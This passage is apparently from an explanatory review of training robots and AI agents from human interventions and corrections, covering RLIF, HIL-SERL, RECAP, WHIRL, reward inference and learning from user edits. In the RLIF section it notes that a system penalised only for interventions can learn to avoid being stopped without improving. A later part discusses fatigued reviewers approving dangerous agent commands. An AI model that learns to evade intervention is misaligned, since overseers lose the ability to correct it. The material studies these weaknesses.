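### What copying leaves out

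Even a perfectly timed correction does not show why the person made it. If people steer a robot arm carrying coffee around a laptop, the policy learns to make that movement when the camera images look similar. It may not make the same detour around a phone or a stack of exam papers, which coffee could also ruin, and it may make the detour even when the cup is empty. Inferring the reason for a correction requires other methods, which compare what the person did with what they could have done.

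Sometimes the record doesn't include the reason for an intervention. Kelly and colleagues note that people have information that the policy never receives. If a driver brakes because of a siren and the car has no microphone, the record pairs hard braking with images of an empty road. A policy that copies this example may learn to brake hard on empty roads.

Imitation also needs an action to imitate, which a bare refusal does not supply. Reward-based training can still treat the refusal as a penalty.

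## Training the system to avoid what people stop

Even a refusal without a reason or a clumsy takeover shows that somebody objected. Engineers can therefore treat each intervention as a sign that the system was heading for a bad outcome, and use reinforcement learning to train it to act in ways that lead to fewer interventions.

### A penalty for each intervention

Copying a last-second rescue, such as a safety driver's emergency braking, does not teach a policy to stay out of danger. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, address this with reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, which works as follows:

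1. The policy acts while a person watches. The person can take over for a few steps whenever something looks wrong.
2. Software gives a reward of −1 to the step just before the person steps in, and 0 to every other step.
3. It stores all the steps, including the policy's good stretches, its mistakes and the person's own actions.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on all of this data to collect as few penalties as possible, and the cycle repeats.

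Nobody has to write a reward function for the task. The reward depends only on when people step in, not on how well they act afterwards, so the policy can become better at the task than they are. For example, most people can see when a two-legged robot is about to fall, even though few could steer its legs.

The researchers tested this with simulated teachers. One teacher controlled a walking robot poorly, scoring about 20 on a scale where a strong reference policy scores 100. HG-DAgger, which copies takeovers, produced a policy that scored 12, while RLIF produced one that scored 103. The gap was smaller with a much better teacher, which scored about 90 at turning a pen in a robotic hand. HG-DAgger scored 73 on that task and RLIF scored 88. A person also supervised a real robotic arm, which learned within 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

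### Tracing a penalty back through four steps

The penalty falls on a single step, but the mistake often happened earlier. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back with this rule:

value of an action = its reward + γ × value of the next action

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and penalties count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop in four steps, and a person then pushes the arm away.

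| Step | What the arm does | Reward | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lifts the cup | 0 | 0.9 × −0.81 = −0.729 |
| 2 | Turns left, towards the laptop | 0 | 0.9 × −0.9 = −0.81 |
| 3 | Moves close to the laptop | 0 | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 |
| 4 | Moves over the laptop's edge | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that in another run the arm turns right at step 2 and delivers the cup without anyone stepping in. Turning right then has a value of 0, compared with −0.81 for turning left, so training makes the right turn more likely. Once the policy turns right, the value of lifting the cup rises to 0.9 × 0 = 0, because lifting no longer leads to an intervention. The arm has learned to choose a different route, whereas a policy that copied the push would have learned only to swerve at the laptop's edge. The arm can learn this only if it, or a person correcting it, has tried the right turn at least once.

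Engineers can also spread the penalty themselves. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the last step before a takeover, 0.03 for the second-to-last and 0.018 for the third-to-last. The penalty shrinks because earlier steps are less likely to have caused the takeover. Completing the task earns 10 points, so the penalties guide the policy without outweighing the reward for success.

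### What RLIF assumes about people

RLIF relies on people stepping in when the system is doing badly. In the simulations, the teacher stepped in about 95% of the time when a value function rated its action better than the policy's by more than a set margin, and about 5% of the time otherwise. The value function could come from a much better policy than the one the teacher used to act, so a weak teacher could still have good judgement. When the weak teacher in the walking task stepped in at random instead, the trained policy's score fell from 103 to 19.

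The theory makes the same distinction between judgement and skill. Let *J* be how far the policy behind the person's judgement falls short of the best possible one, and *S* how far the person's own performance falls short. RLIF's shortfall is then at most

min(*J*, *S*) + δ × ε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the margin at which the person steps in, and ε measures how often the trained policy's choices differ from the person's. For copying, *S* replaces the minimum. If γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, and with δ = 1 and ε = 5%, the last term is 5. For a person with perfect judgement (*J* = 0) and mediocre skill (*S* = 20), the limit is then 5 for RLIF and 25 for copying. The proof also assumes that people would not object to a system that acted exactly as they do, which is doubtful for people who know they lack skill at the task.

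Real people intervene differently from the simulated teachers. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that they respond more to stalled progress than to single bad actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action taken 20 steps before a penalty receives about 12% of it, so a single penalty only weakly discourages the actions that began a stall. Because RLIF penalizes only interventions, a system can also learn to avoid being stopped without behaving any better.

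### Rewarding success and learning from rescues

Another approach is to reward the system for finishing the task and use interventions to show it how. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that does this with two stores of data. The first starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and human corrections are added during training. The second holds the same corrections along with the robot's own attempts. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so the robot's many attempts do not crowd out the human data.

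The reward comes from a separate image classifier, which gives a point when the task looks complete and nothing otherwise. The researchers typically trained it on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes to collect. An intervention carries no penalty. It is meant to get the robot out of trouble and into situations from which it can succeed.

On tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a car dashboard, HIL-SERL succeeded in every test, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Most tasks had 100 test runs, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Policies that copied people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, although most of them had as many training runs and a comparable amount of correction. They also took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL was faster because a discounted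 reward is worth more when it comes sooner, whereas policies that copy people also copy their slowness.

Without corrections, the same algorithm inserted the memory card in only 48% of attempts and never assembled the dashboard, even with 200 demonstrations. Other groups have found HIL-SERL less dependable. In tests by Iavorskaia and colleagues, it failed completely at threading a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in. However, they were promoting their own method and allowed only 45 minutes of training.

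Rewarding success can also reward the mistakes that people correct. Suppose the arm moves over the laptop, a person guides it away, and three steps later the arm earns one point for delivering the cup safely. If training credits each step with the later reward, discounted by 0.9 per step, the move over the laptop gets 0.9³ = 0.73 points, even though the person did the rescuing. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates, especially early in training.

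Later methods try to correct this in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, take up to ten of the robot's actions before each intervention and lower their values below those of actions learned from successful human work. Teegavarapu and colleagues give human corrections a bonus but estimate future rewards with a second value function that leaves it out, so the bonus cannot raise the value of the mistake that led to the correction. In their tests, this raised success rates by 10% to 50% over competing methods.

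### Judging every action

A reward for finishing a long task gives little information about which of its thousands of movements were good. The company Physical Intelligence addressed this with a method called RECAP, which it used to train the robot model π∗0.6. The model takes camera images and a command in everyday language, such as "make me an espresso", and produces the movements of two arms (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*).

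People first label each attempt as a success or a failure. A value function then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and to give very low scores to situations that end in failure. The software evaluates an action by comparing the predictions before and after it. Suppose the prediction is 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it is 30. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50, so its actions have an advantage of +20. If it instead drops a cup and the prediction after those 50 steps is 80, the advantage is −30.

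During training, each action comes with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The model learns to produce both kinds of action. When the robot is running, the software supplies the word "positive" so that the model produces the better kind. RECAP can therefore use failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

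Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and rely on the robot's own attempts to improve speed and finer details.

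Adding data from the robot's own work more than doubled its hourly rate of success at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate on both. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except the varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

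It is hard to tell how much the interventions contributed. For box assembly, each of two rounds included 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions, and the robot's output doubled only after the second round. But in a simpler laundry task, two rounds of 300 attempts raised output by 50% without corrections. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded in 97% of attempts. People still had to label the results and reset the scene between attempts.

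### Predicting the next takeover

RLIF and Res-HIL use a takeover to change the rewards of steps that have already happened. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, a system that uses past takeovers to predict the next one. WHIRL controls a robotic hand with 16 joints, which an operator can take over by pressing a pedal. A model predicts the chance that the operator will be in control at the next step, given the current situation and a possible action. Training then steers the policy away from actions with a high predicted chance of takeover.

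WHIRL keeps this prediction out of the reward and the value function because the prediction reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger. If an operator nervously takes over whenever the hand nears the edge of the table, a penalty in the reward would also lower the estimated value of every earlier movement that leads there, as it does in RLIF. In WHIRL, the prediction influences the choice of action without changing the estimate of how well the task will go.

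The tests added one ingredient at a time. These are the success rates without human help, from 30 attempts for each of the first three tasks and 20 for each of the others:

| Task | Copying demonstrations | Plus reinforcement learning | Plus operator takeovers | Plus WHIRL's predictive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 66.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 63.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
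| Pick up and place an object | 43.3% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Pull open a drawer | 55.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Open a drawer, fill it and close it | 35.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |

Takeovers alone made almost no difference in WHIRL, unlike in HIL-SERL, perhaps because WHIRL began with a policy that already succeeded fairly often and needed less intervention. The predictive model helped on all five tasks, although some of the individual gaps could be due to chance. On the drawer task, it also cut the share of steps the operator controlled near the end of training from 11.3% to 1.8%.

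The model predicts takeovers, rewards and the end of an attempt, so the last column does not isolate the effect of predicting takeovers. In a separate test on two tasks, interventions took longer to die away when the researchers switched off only the use of the takeover prediction, which suggests that it helps. However, a single operator supervised all the training and knew which method was running. The operator also kept strictly to taking over only when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost the object. Ordinary users would be harder to predict, and Yin and colleagues note that a more cautious or bolder operator might require recalibration.

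### Letting software do some of the intervening

Even if takeovers become rare, someone has to watch for when they are needed. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a learned system that steps in when a robot's progress stalls, and attributes most of the burden of supervised training to slow, unproductive attempts rather than disasters. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), keeps learning when to help as the robot improves.

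At each decision point, its software chooses what controls the arm. It can leave the current policy in charge, steer the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. It learns the value of each choice from the results, minus a penalty for using help. It occasionally withholds help for a while, because otherwise it might keep relying on the program and never detect that the policy had improved. A person can still override everything for safety.

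On five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the average success rate was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL with the same training budget. People controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. The robot did not need less help overall, since people and software together controlled 56% of the steps, but software provided nearly all of it. That help depended on a planning program prepared in advance. Without the program, success fell to zero on both tasks that the researchers checked.

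People still provide demonstrations, define success and stop the robot when it becomes unsafe. They are also the only source of judgements about what is acceptable. The software steps in when it predicts that doing so will improve the result on the task, so it has no basis for stopping an arm that carries a cup over a laptop without spilling. A training run with few human interventions takes less human effort, but its records contain less information about what people want.

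### When to copy and when to penalise

Copying suits tasks that people can do well, especially when failed attempts have serious consequences. It needs no measure of success, and it was enough by itself in Ai and colleagues' tests. It also preserves the way people do a task. In one of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tests, a robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge first. HIL-SERL pushed the lid straight through in 16% of attempts, which could damage the parts.

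Reinforcement learning is preferable when people can recognise trouble but cannot perform the task well, or when the robot could be faster than they are. It needs a reliable way to tell success from failure and many attempts in which failure is safe.

Combining penalties with copying often works better than using either alone. With both, Res-HIL reached 100% success on an easy peg-insertion task in 8 minutes. Without the penalties it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and without the copying only 20%. The best mixture may also vary within a task. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) adjusts the balance to the situation, so the policy can depart from human actions where the value function rates another action higher.

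The methods also differ in how they treat a wrong intervention:

| Method | The person takes over for no good reason | The person takes over at the right time but acts clumsily |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies an unnecessary movement | Copies the clumsiness |
| RLIF | Penalises a good action and the steps that led to it | Still penalises the mistake, and can improve on the correction |
| HIL-SERL | Loses some time, since the reward depends on the result | Can improve on the correction, but may overvalue the mistake before it |
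| RECAP | Labels the unnecessary movement as good | Labels the clumsy movement as good |
| WHIRL | Learns to avoid a harmless situation | Still learns which situation to avoid |

Occasional false alarms do little damage to RLIF if they are random. If people stop 95% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, the average penalties are 0.95 and 0.05, so training still favours the good actions. Consistent errors do more damage. An operator who stops every fast movement will train the robot to move slowly. One who always overlooks a certain mistake will teach the system that the mistake is acceptable, because RLIF gives it a penalty of 0, the same as good work.

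Tired reviewers would also weaken the training signal for a software agent. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and in ordinary use people refuse about 3% of prompts. If people refused dangerous and harmless commands at those rates during training, the average penalties would be 0.136 and 0.03, respectively. Dangerous commands would still score worse, but training would need far more examples to detect the difference, and people would have approved most of the dangerous commands.

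## Inferring what people want from their corrections

A robot arm trained with penalties can learn to keep away from a laptop without learning why people objected. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, finds the reward function that best explains what people do. If the software infers that someone dislikes coffee near laptops, the arm can plan a suitable path even when the laptop is on the other side of the desk.

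### Interventions as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat an intervention as a choice from a set of options. The better an option serves what the person wants, the more likely they are to choose it:

P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c*))) ÷ Σ exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c′*)))

- P(*c* | *r*, *C*) is the probability that the person makes choice *c*, if *r* describes what they want and *C* is the set of options they have.
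- *r* is a candidate reward function, which scores robot behaviour.
- ψ, the grounding function, translates a choice into robot behaviour, because *r* can score a movement but not a button press. If a choice could lead to several movements, the formula uses their average score.
- β is the rationality parameter. At 0 the person chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably they choose the best option.
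- exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*. The sum Σ runs over every option *c′* in *C*.

The software then updates its estimate with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the earlier probability of each candidate *r* by the probability that someone with those wishes would have made this choice, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

The options are often implicit, so engineers have to decide what the person could have done instead:

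| What the person does | Options they are assumed to have | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Standing still from now on, or finishing the planned movement |
| Pushes the arm | Every push they could have given | The planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Supplies a better path | The new path or the old one | The path itself |
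| Gives an instruction | Everything they could have said | Any movement that fits the words |

If a person stops a robot arm without showing it what to do instead, a policy has no action to copy. But the stop can still be read as a preference for a motionless arm over the rest of the planned movement. Not intervening is also a choice, so it is evidence of what the person wants.

### What a push and a silence reveal

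Suppose an arm is about to carry coffee over a laptop. The software considers two possibilities, that the person minds this or that they don't, and gives each a probability of 50%. Leaving the arm on its path scores −3 if they mind and 0 if they don't. Pushing it onto a safe path scores −1 either way, because pushing takes effort. With β = 1, the probability of a push is

- *e*⁻¹ ÷ (*e*⁻¹ + *e*⁻³) = 0.88 if the person minds
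- *e*⁻¹ ÷ (*e*⁻¹ + *e*⁰) = 0.27 if they do not.

If the person pushes, the probability that they mind rises to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If they do nothing, the two likelihoods are 0.12 and 0.73, and the probability falls to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.73), or about 14%.

These results depend on β. At β = 3, a push would raise the probability to about 95%, because a more rational person would rarely push without a reason. At β = 0, the probability would stay at 50%.

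These estimates also depend on whether the person was watching. If the person was looking away half the time, the probability of silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56 if they mind and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.87 if they don't. Silence then lowers the probability that they mind only to about 39%. A push still raises it to 77%, since anyone who pushed must have been looking.

A longer silence is not always much stronger evidence that a person doesn't mind what the system is doing. Suppose the arm makes the same trip five times and nobody touches it. If the person looked away at random on half the trips, the probability that they mind falls to about 10%. If they were equally likely to have watched all five trips or to have been out of the room for all of them, it falls only to 45%, because the long silence probably means that nobody was there.

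People often stop reading approval prompts. Suppose reviewers refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and 3% of harmless ones. If a command has a 50% chance of being dangerous before review, an approval lowers that chance only to 47%, but a refusal raises it to 82%. Engineers who infer preferences from such records should therefore give refusals far more weight than approvals.

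### From a push to new weights

A real reward function has several weights, and the software cannot check every combination while a cup is in the air. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, keep only the most likely set of weights and adjust it after each push:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α × (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Here θ is the set of weights and ξ_R is the path the robot planned. ξ_H is the path the person seems to want, which the software computes by smoothly bending the planned path in the direction of the push. Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task.

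In the earlier coffee example, the direct path was 1.0 metre long, with 0.3 metres above the laptop, and the detour was 1.2 metres long. Let the weights start at −1 per metre of length and 0 per metre above the laptop. Suppose a push bends the direct path into the detour and α is 1. The detour has 0.2 metres more length and 0.3 metres less above the laptop, so

- the length weight becomes −1 + 0.2 = −0.8
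- the laptop weight becomes 0 − 0.3 = −0.3.

The direct path now scores −0.89 and the detour −0.96, so the arm returns to the direct path. After a second identical push, both weights are −0.6. The direct path then scores −0.78 and the detour −0.72, so the arm goes around the laptop. With a larger α, one push would be enough, but an accidental bump would also have a larger effect.

The rule adjusts every feature that a push changes, so the pushes also weakened the penalty on length, even though the person may not like long paths at all.

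Bajcsy and colleagues asked ten people to compare this arm with one that yielded to pushes but did not learn. On a seven-point scale, the participants rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other arm 1.7, but they found the learning arm no easier to predict. The arm had only two features to consider in each task, its speed and the one that people had to correct. With ten or twenty features, it would be much harder to work out which one a push was meant to correct.

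The rule also treats each push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that this loses information, because the corrections a person makes during one task are connected. For example, a second push may only repair a side effect of the first.

### What the person expects the robot to do

People usually step in before the robot has done anything wrong, so they act on a prediction. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include that prediction in their model. They describe a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to intervene if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and if the jar is made of glass and not plastic. In the model,

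probability of intervening = F(*Q*(person) − *Q*(robot) − *c*)

*Q*(person) is the value of what the person would do in the robot's place, and *Q*(robot) is the average value of what the person expects the robot to do. The cost *c* reflects the effort of intervening. F, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. For example, F(0) is 50% and F(2) is 98%.

Suppose breaking the glass jar scores −6, knocking over the plastic one scores −1, the person's own movement would score 0, and *c* is 1. Someone who expects a collision half the time intervenes with probability F(3 − 1) = 98% for glass and F(0.5 − 1) = 31% for plastic. Someone who trusts the robot and expects a collision only 5% of the time intervenes for glass with probability F(0.3 − 1) = 24%. Both people care equally about the glass jar, but if the second person didn't intervene, software that ignored their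 expectations would infer that they cared less.

MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do. It needs no reward function, because it assumes that people choose their actions by the exponential formula with β = 1. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities under the person's own policy, which the robot's policy learns to match. Moments without an intervention also help train the policy, since they suggest that the person expected the robot to do well enough. After training, only the policy controls the robot.

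MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each on a real robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. HG-DAgger, Sirius and a similar method barely improved on the same task. MILE also came first or tied for first on four simulated tasks, but it had an advantage there because the simulated person used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in. A study with ten people is better evidence for the formula, which predicted their interventions more accurately than either an ordinary neural network or always predicting that they would not step in.

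The model covers only the present moment, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that people's expectations of the robot are accurate. Participants in the study watched three of the robot's runs before they began, but a new user might not know what to expect.

People's reactions to a robot's record may also differ from what the formula predicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and 25% for the others. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the less competent robot and to give the more competent one corrections it did not need, which was the opposite of what the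 researchers expected.

With a fixed *c*, MILE's formula predicts more interventions when people expect a robot to fail. The opposite happened, possibly because people tired of correcting a robot that was usually wrong. They had heard that it was learning from them, but it was following a script and never improved. Another push may then have seemed less worth the effort, which would mean that *c* rises over a session. Whatever the reason, when someone doesn't intervene, it can mean different things depending on how well the robot has done so far.

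### When people correct and how they do it

Corrections differ in when they start as well as in their direction, but the methods so far make little use of what the robot did in the seconds before a correction. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that timing helps software infer a person's goal at the start of a correction, when the only other information is where the person gripped the robot's arm and which way they began to move it. Timing added little once the person had let go, probably because they had released the arm close to the goal.

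Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, later used both timing and content to learn value functions. Their data consisted of 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised an arm picking up and placing objects. (They credit the data to the 2025 study of good and bad robots, although the paper on that study reports only 60 people.) They turned each correction into pairs of situations in which one should have a higher value than the other:

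- **How the person corrected.** The software divides the corrected path and the path it replaced into 30 matching points. At each point, the corrected path should have the higher value.
- **When the person corrected.** People presumably step in because things are getting worse, so each moment before the correction should have a higher value than the next. In another version, the value first rises to a peak and then falls.

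A neural network learns values that fit as many of these pairs as possible. This only requires the correction to be better than what the robot was about to do, not the best possible movement. The researchers trained one network on how people corrected the robot and another on when they did, and combined the two outputs.

Nobody can observe a person's true value function, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the learned functions on two related tasks. The first was inferring where the person wanted the object to go, from about 2,500 positions on a 1-centimetre grid. In preliminary tests, the mismatch between the predicted and true goals, where 0 is perfect, was 0.07 for the network trained on how people corrected and 0.16 for the one trained on when they corrected. Comparing whole paths instead of matching points gave a mismatch of 0.70. Simple weighted sums of features, like those in the coffee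 example, gave 1.57 even with matching points.

The second task was to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. Information about timing worked better here, and the network trained on steadily falling values was off by about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for the one trained on how people corrected. Shuffling the order of the past values worsened predictions for five of the six models, so these models were using the pattern over time. The exception was the network trained on how people corrected, point by point.

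In the final comparison, the combined model had the lowest error in inferring goals and the second lowest in predicting corrections. It was not significantly better than the best single network on either task, so its advantage is that one model can do both.

On both tasks, the combined model also beat MILE-2V, a version of MILE that the researchers adapted to learn two value functions instead of a policy. This doesn't show that it would beat the original MILE, which trains a robot to act. When tested on people whose corrections were not in the training data, the combined model did about as well as before, while MILE-2V became significantly worse at inferring goals.

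That result is encouraging, but everyone in the experiment had the same instructions about where the shapes belonged. The result suggests that different people correct a robot in similar ways when they want the same thing. The experiment did not test whether the method can distinguish people who want different things.

The software also had two advantages in predicting when people would step in that a working robot might not have. It was given the true goal, and every run in the data ended in a correction, so it only had to predict when the person would step in, not whether they would. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people need to make.

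### When the real reason is missing

All these methods compare explanations that engineers have given the software or that its features can express. If the real reason is not among them, the software may choose a wrong one. In the coffee example, suppose the person pushed the arm because it was about to spill coffee on their sleeve. The software tested only whether they minded coffee over the laptop, so it would still assign a 77% probability that they did. More pushes for the same reason would raise the probability of that wrong answer.

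Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that a robot should learn less from corrections it cannot explain. They stop treating β as fixed and estimate it from each correction. A low β would normally mean that the person is choosing almost at random, but it can also mean that they are pursuing something the robot doesn't know about. For a push, the estimate is

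β = *k* ÷ (2λ × (|*u*|² − |*u*\*|²))

Here *u* is the person's push and *u*\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. *k* is the number of directions in which the person can push, one per joint, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose an arm has seven joints, λ is 1, and the robot knows only about height above the table. If a person pushes almost straight down with a strength of 3.2 when 3 would have been enough, β is 7 ÷ (2 × 1.24), or about 2.8. If they push mostly sideways with a strength of 5 and lower the arm by the same amount, β is 7 ÷ (2 × 16), or about 0.2. The sideways part of the second push must have had some other purpose.

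The software converts β into *p*, the probability that the known features explain the push. To learn how to do this, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot should have been able to explain. The update rule then becomes

θ(new) = θ(old) + α × *p* × (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

If *p* is 1, this is the rule from Bajcsy and colleagues. If *p* is 0.1, the first push in the coffee example changes the laptop weight from 0 to −0.03 instead of −0.3.

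Another 12 people tested the method on a real robot arm, correcting either how high it carried a cup or how it tilted the cup. When the robot knew about the relevant feature, the new rule did about as well as the old one. When it didn't, the new rule left the robot closer to the desired behaviour, and participants noticed fewer unwanted changes. But the robot only avoided learning something false. It still didn't learn what they wanted, so the person would have to keep correcting it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could instead stop and ask when no explanation fits.

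The method can miss the problem when a known feature changes along with the unknown one. In one test, 12 people guided the arm to keep coffee away from their bodies, a preference the robot's model did not include. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the person was avoiding the laptop. Other people took a short path past the laptop, and combining the paths from all 12 people lowered the robot's confidence. Corrections from varied situations are therefore more useful than repeated corrections in the same one.

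Confidence can also be low when no reason is missing. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best path dropped the cup straight down and then skimmed the surface. Most people lowered it gradually because that felt natural, so the software rated a single demonstration as clumsy even though its model included the right feature. The method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people move. It may also work less well with large neural networks, which can explain almost any single correction in some way.

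### When the robot is wrong about the alternatives

Even software that accounts for the right reason may misjudge what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) calls this choice-set misspecification and gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed a larger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like paying more for fewer peanuts. Similarly, someone correcting a robot arm that is carrying coffee over a laptop may lift the arm higher because they cannot reach far enough to push it around the laptop. If the software assumes they could have pushed it around, it will learn that they prefer coffee high above the laptop to coffee beside it.

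Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had, using small simulated worlds where the robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. Most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The worst ones occurred when the best option was unavailable to the person, and the robot both overlooked some of the person's real options and considered others the person did not have. These mistakes reduced reward by about 2.1 points on average, compared with 0.2 or less for the other kinds. In one case, the person had only bad routes and chose the less bad one. Every alternative the robot considered was better than that route, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

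The results suggest that overestimating how many options a person considered is generally safer than underestimating it, because the person's choice is then less likely to look like the worst one available. But the researchers chose most of the options at random, and real people overlook options in more systematic ways. In a test where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot assumed the person was considering other routes too, and it still learned badly.

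Ignoring whether the person was watching is also a mistake of this kind. A person who is looking away from the arm cannot choose to push it, so their only option is silence. The calculation that gave 39% instead of 14% averaged over two sets of options, one for a person who was watching and one for a person who was not. To use it, engineers need to estimate how often people are watching. They could use a gaze-tracking camera or, for a software agent, check whether the approval window was open on the screen.

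## Turning corrections into common sense and shared values

Suppose a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, and the arm correctly infers that they were protecting the laptop, not keeping coffee off their sleeve. The next desk has a phone, a stack of books and a sleeping cat. The arm cannot infer from that push which of these to avoid, because many different rules would have led the person to push it away from the laptop.

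### How far one push reaches

Here are five rules the person might have in mind, with what each implies for other things on a desk:

| Never carry coffee over... | Laptop | Phone | Books | Sleeping cat | Steel tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptops | avoid | | | | |
| electronics | avoid | avoid | | | |
| objects that coffee would ruin | avoid | avoid | avoid | | |
| anything that coffee would ruin or hurt | avoid | avoid | avoid | avoid | |
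| anything at all | avoid | avoid | avoid | avoid | avoid |

All five hypotheses predict the push equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If each starts at 20%, there is a 60% probability that the arm should avoid the books and a 40% probability that it should avoid the cat.

A second push over another laptop would not help, but a push over the books would eliminate the first two rules and raise the probability for the cat to 67%. The arm could also ask about the books, which would eliminate two or three of the five rules, depending on the answer. Asking about the tray would probably eliminate only one.

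A spoken reason can convey more than several pushes. If the person says that hot coffee could hurt someone or ruin something, only the fourth rule fits. The reason also implies that an empty cup can go anywhere, which none of the rules mentions. *AdaMem* (2026), a test of what assistants learn to remember, includes both kinds of correction. Some state the preference, and others give only the right answer, so the assistant must infer the preference.

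A language model is trained on text about spilled coffee and startled cats, so it can give the rules unequal probabilities from the start. If it gives the fourth rule 70% and divides the rest equally, the probability for the cat is 77.5% before anyone has corrected the arm near an animal. But general knowledge doesn't include the fact that this person is happy to have coffee over their old newspapers.

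### Learning from edited text

The same problem arises when a user edits a language-model agent's draft. The edit shows what the user preferred this time, but not when they would prefer it again. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for this called PRELUDE and a method called CIPHER. After a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores the description with a numerical summary of the document. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds up to five similar ones, combines the preferences stored with them and adds the result to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

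GPT-4 simulated a user with a different style preference for each type of document. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced editing by up to 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. Another method applied its lessons too widely by keeping a single, continually updated preference for all documents, and its summaries needed 20% more editing than those of the agent that learned nothing.

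Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, retrain a model on the edits users make to its drafts. They can train it to copy the edited text, to prefer the edited text over its own draft, or to produce drafts that need less editing. Copying works badly if the user fixed only the worst sentence, because the model also learns from the mediocre ones left unchanged. Training the model to prefer the edited text assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft. Training it to reduce editing takes into account how much the user changed, but a user who gives up on a bad draft and leaves it unedited looks satisfied.

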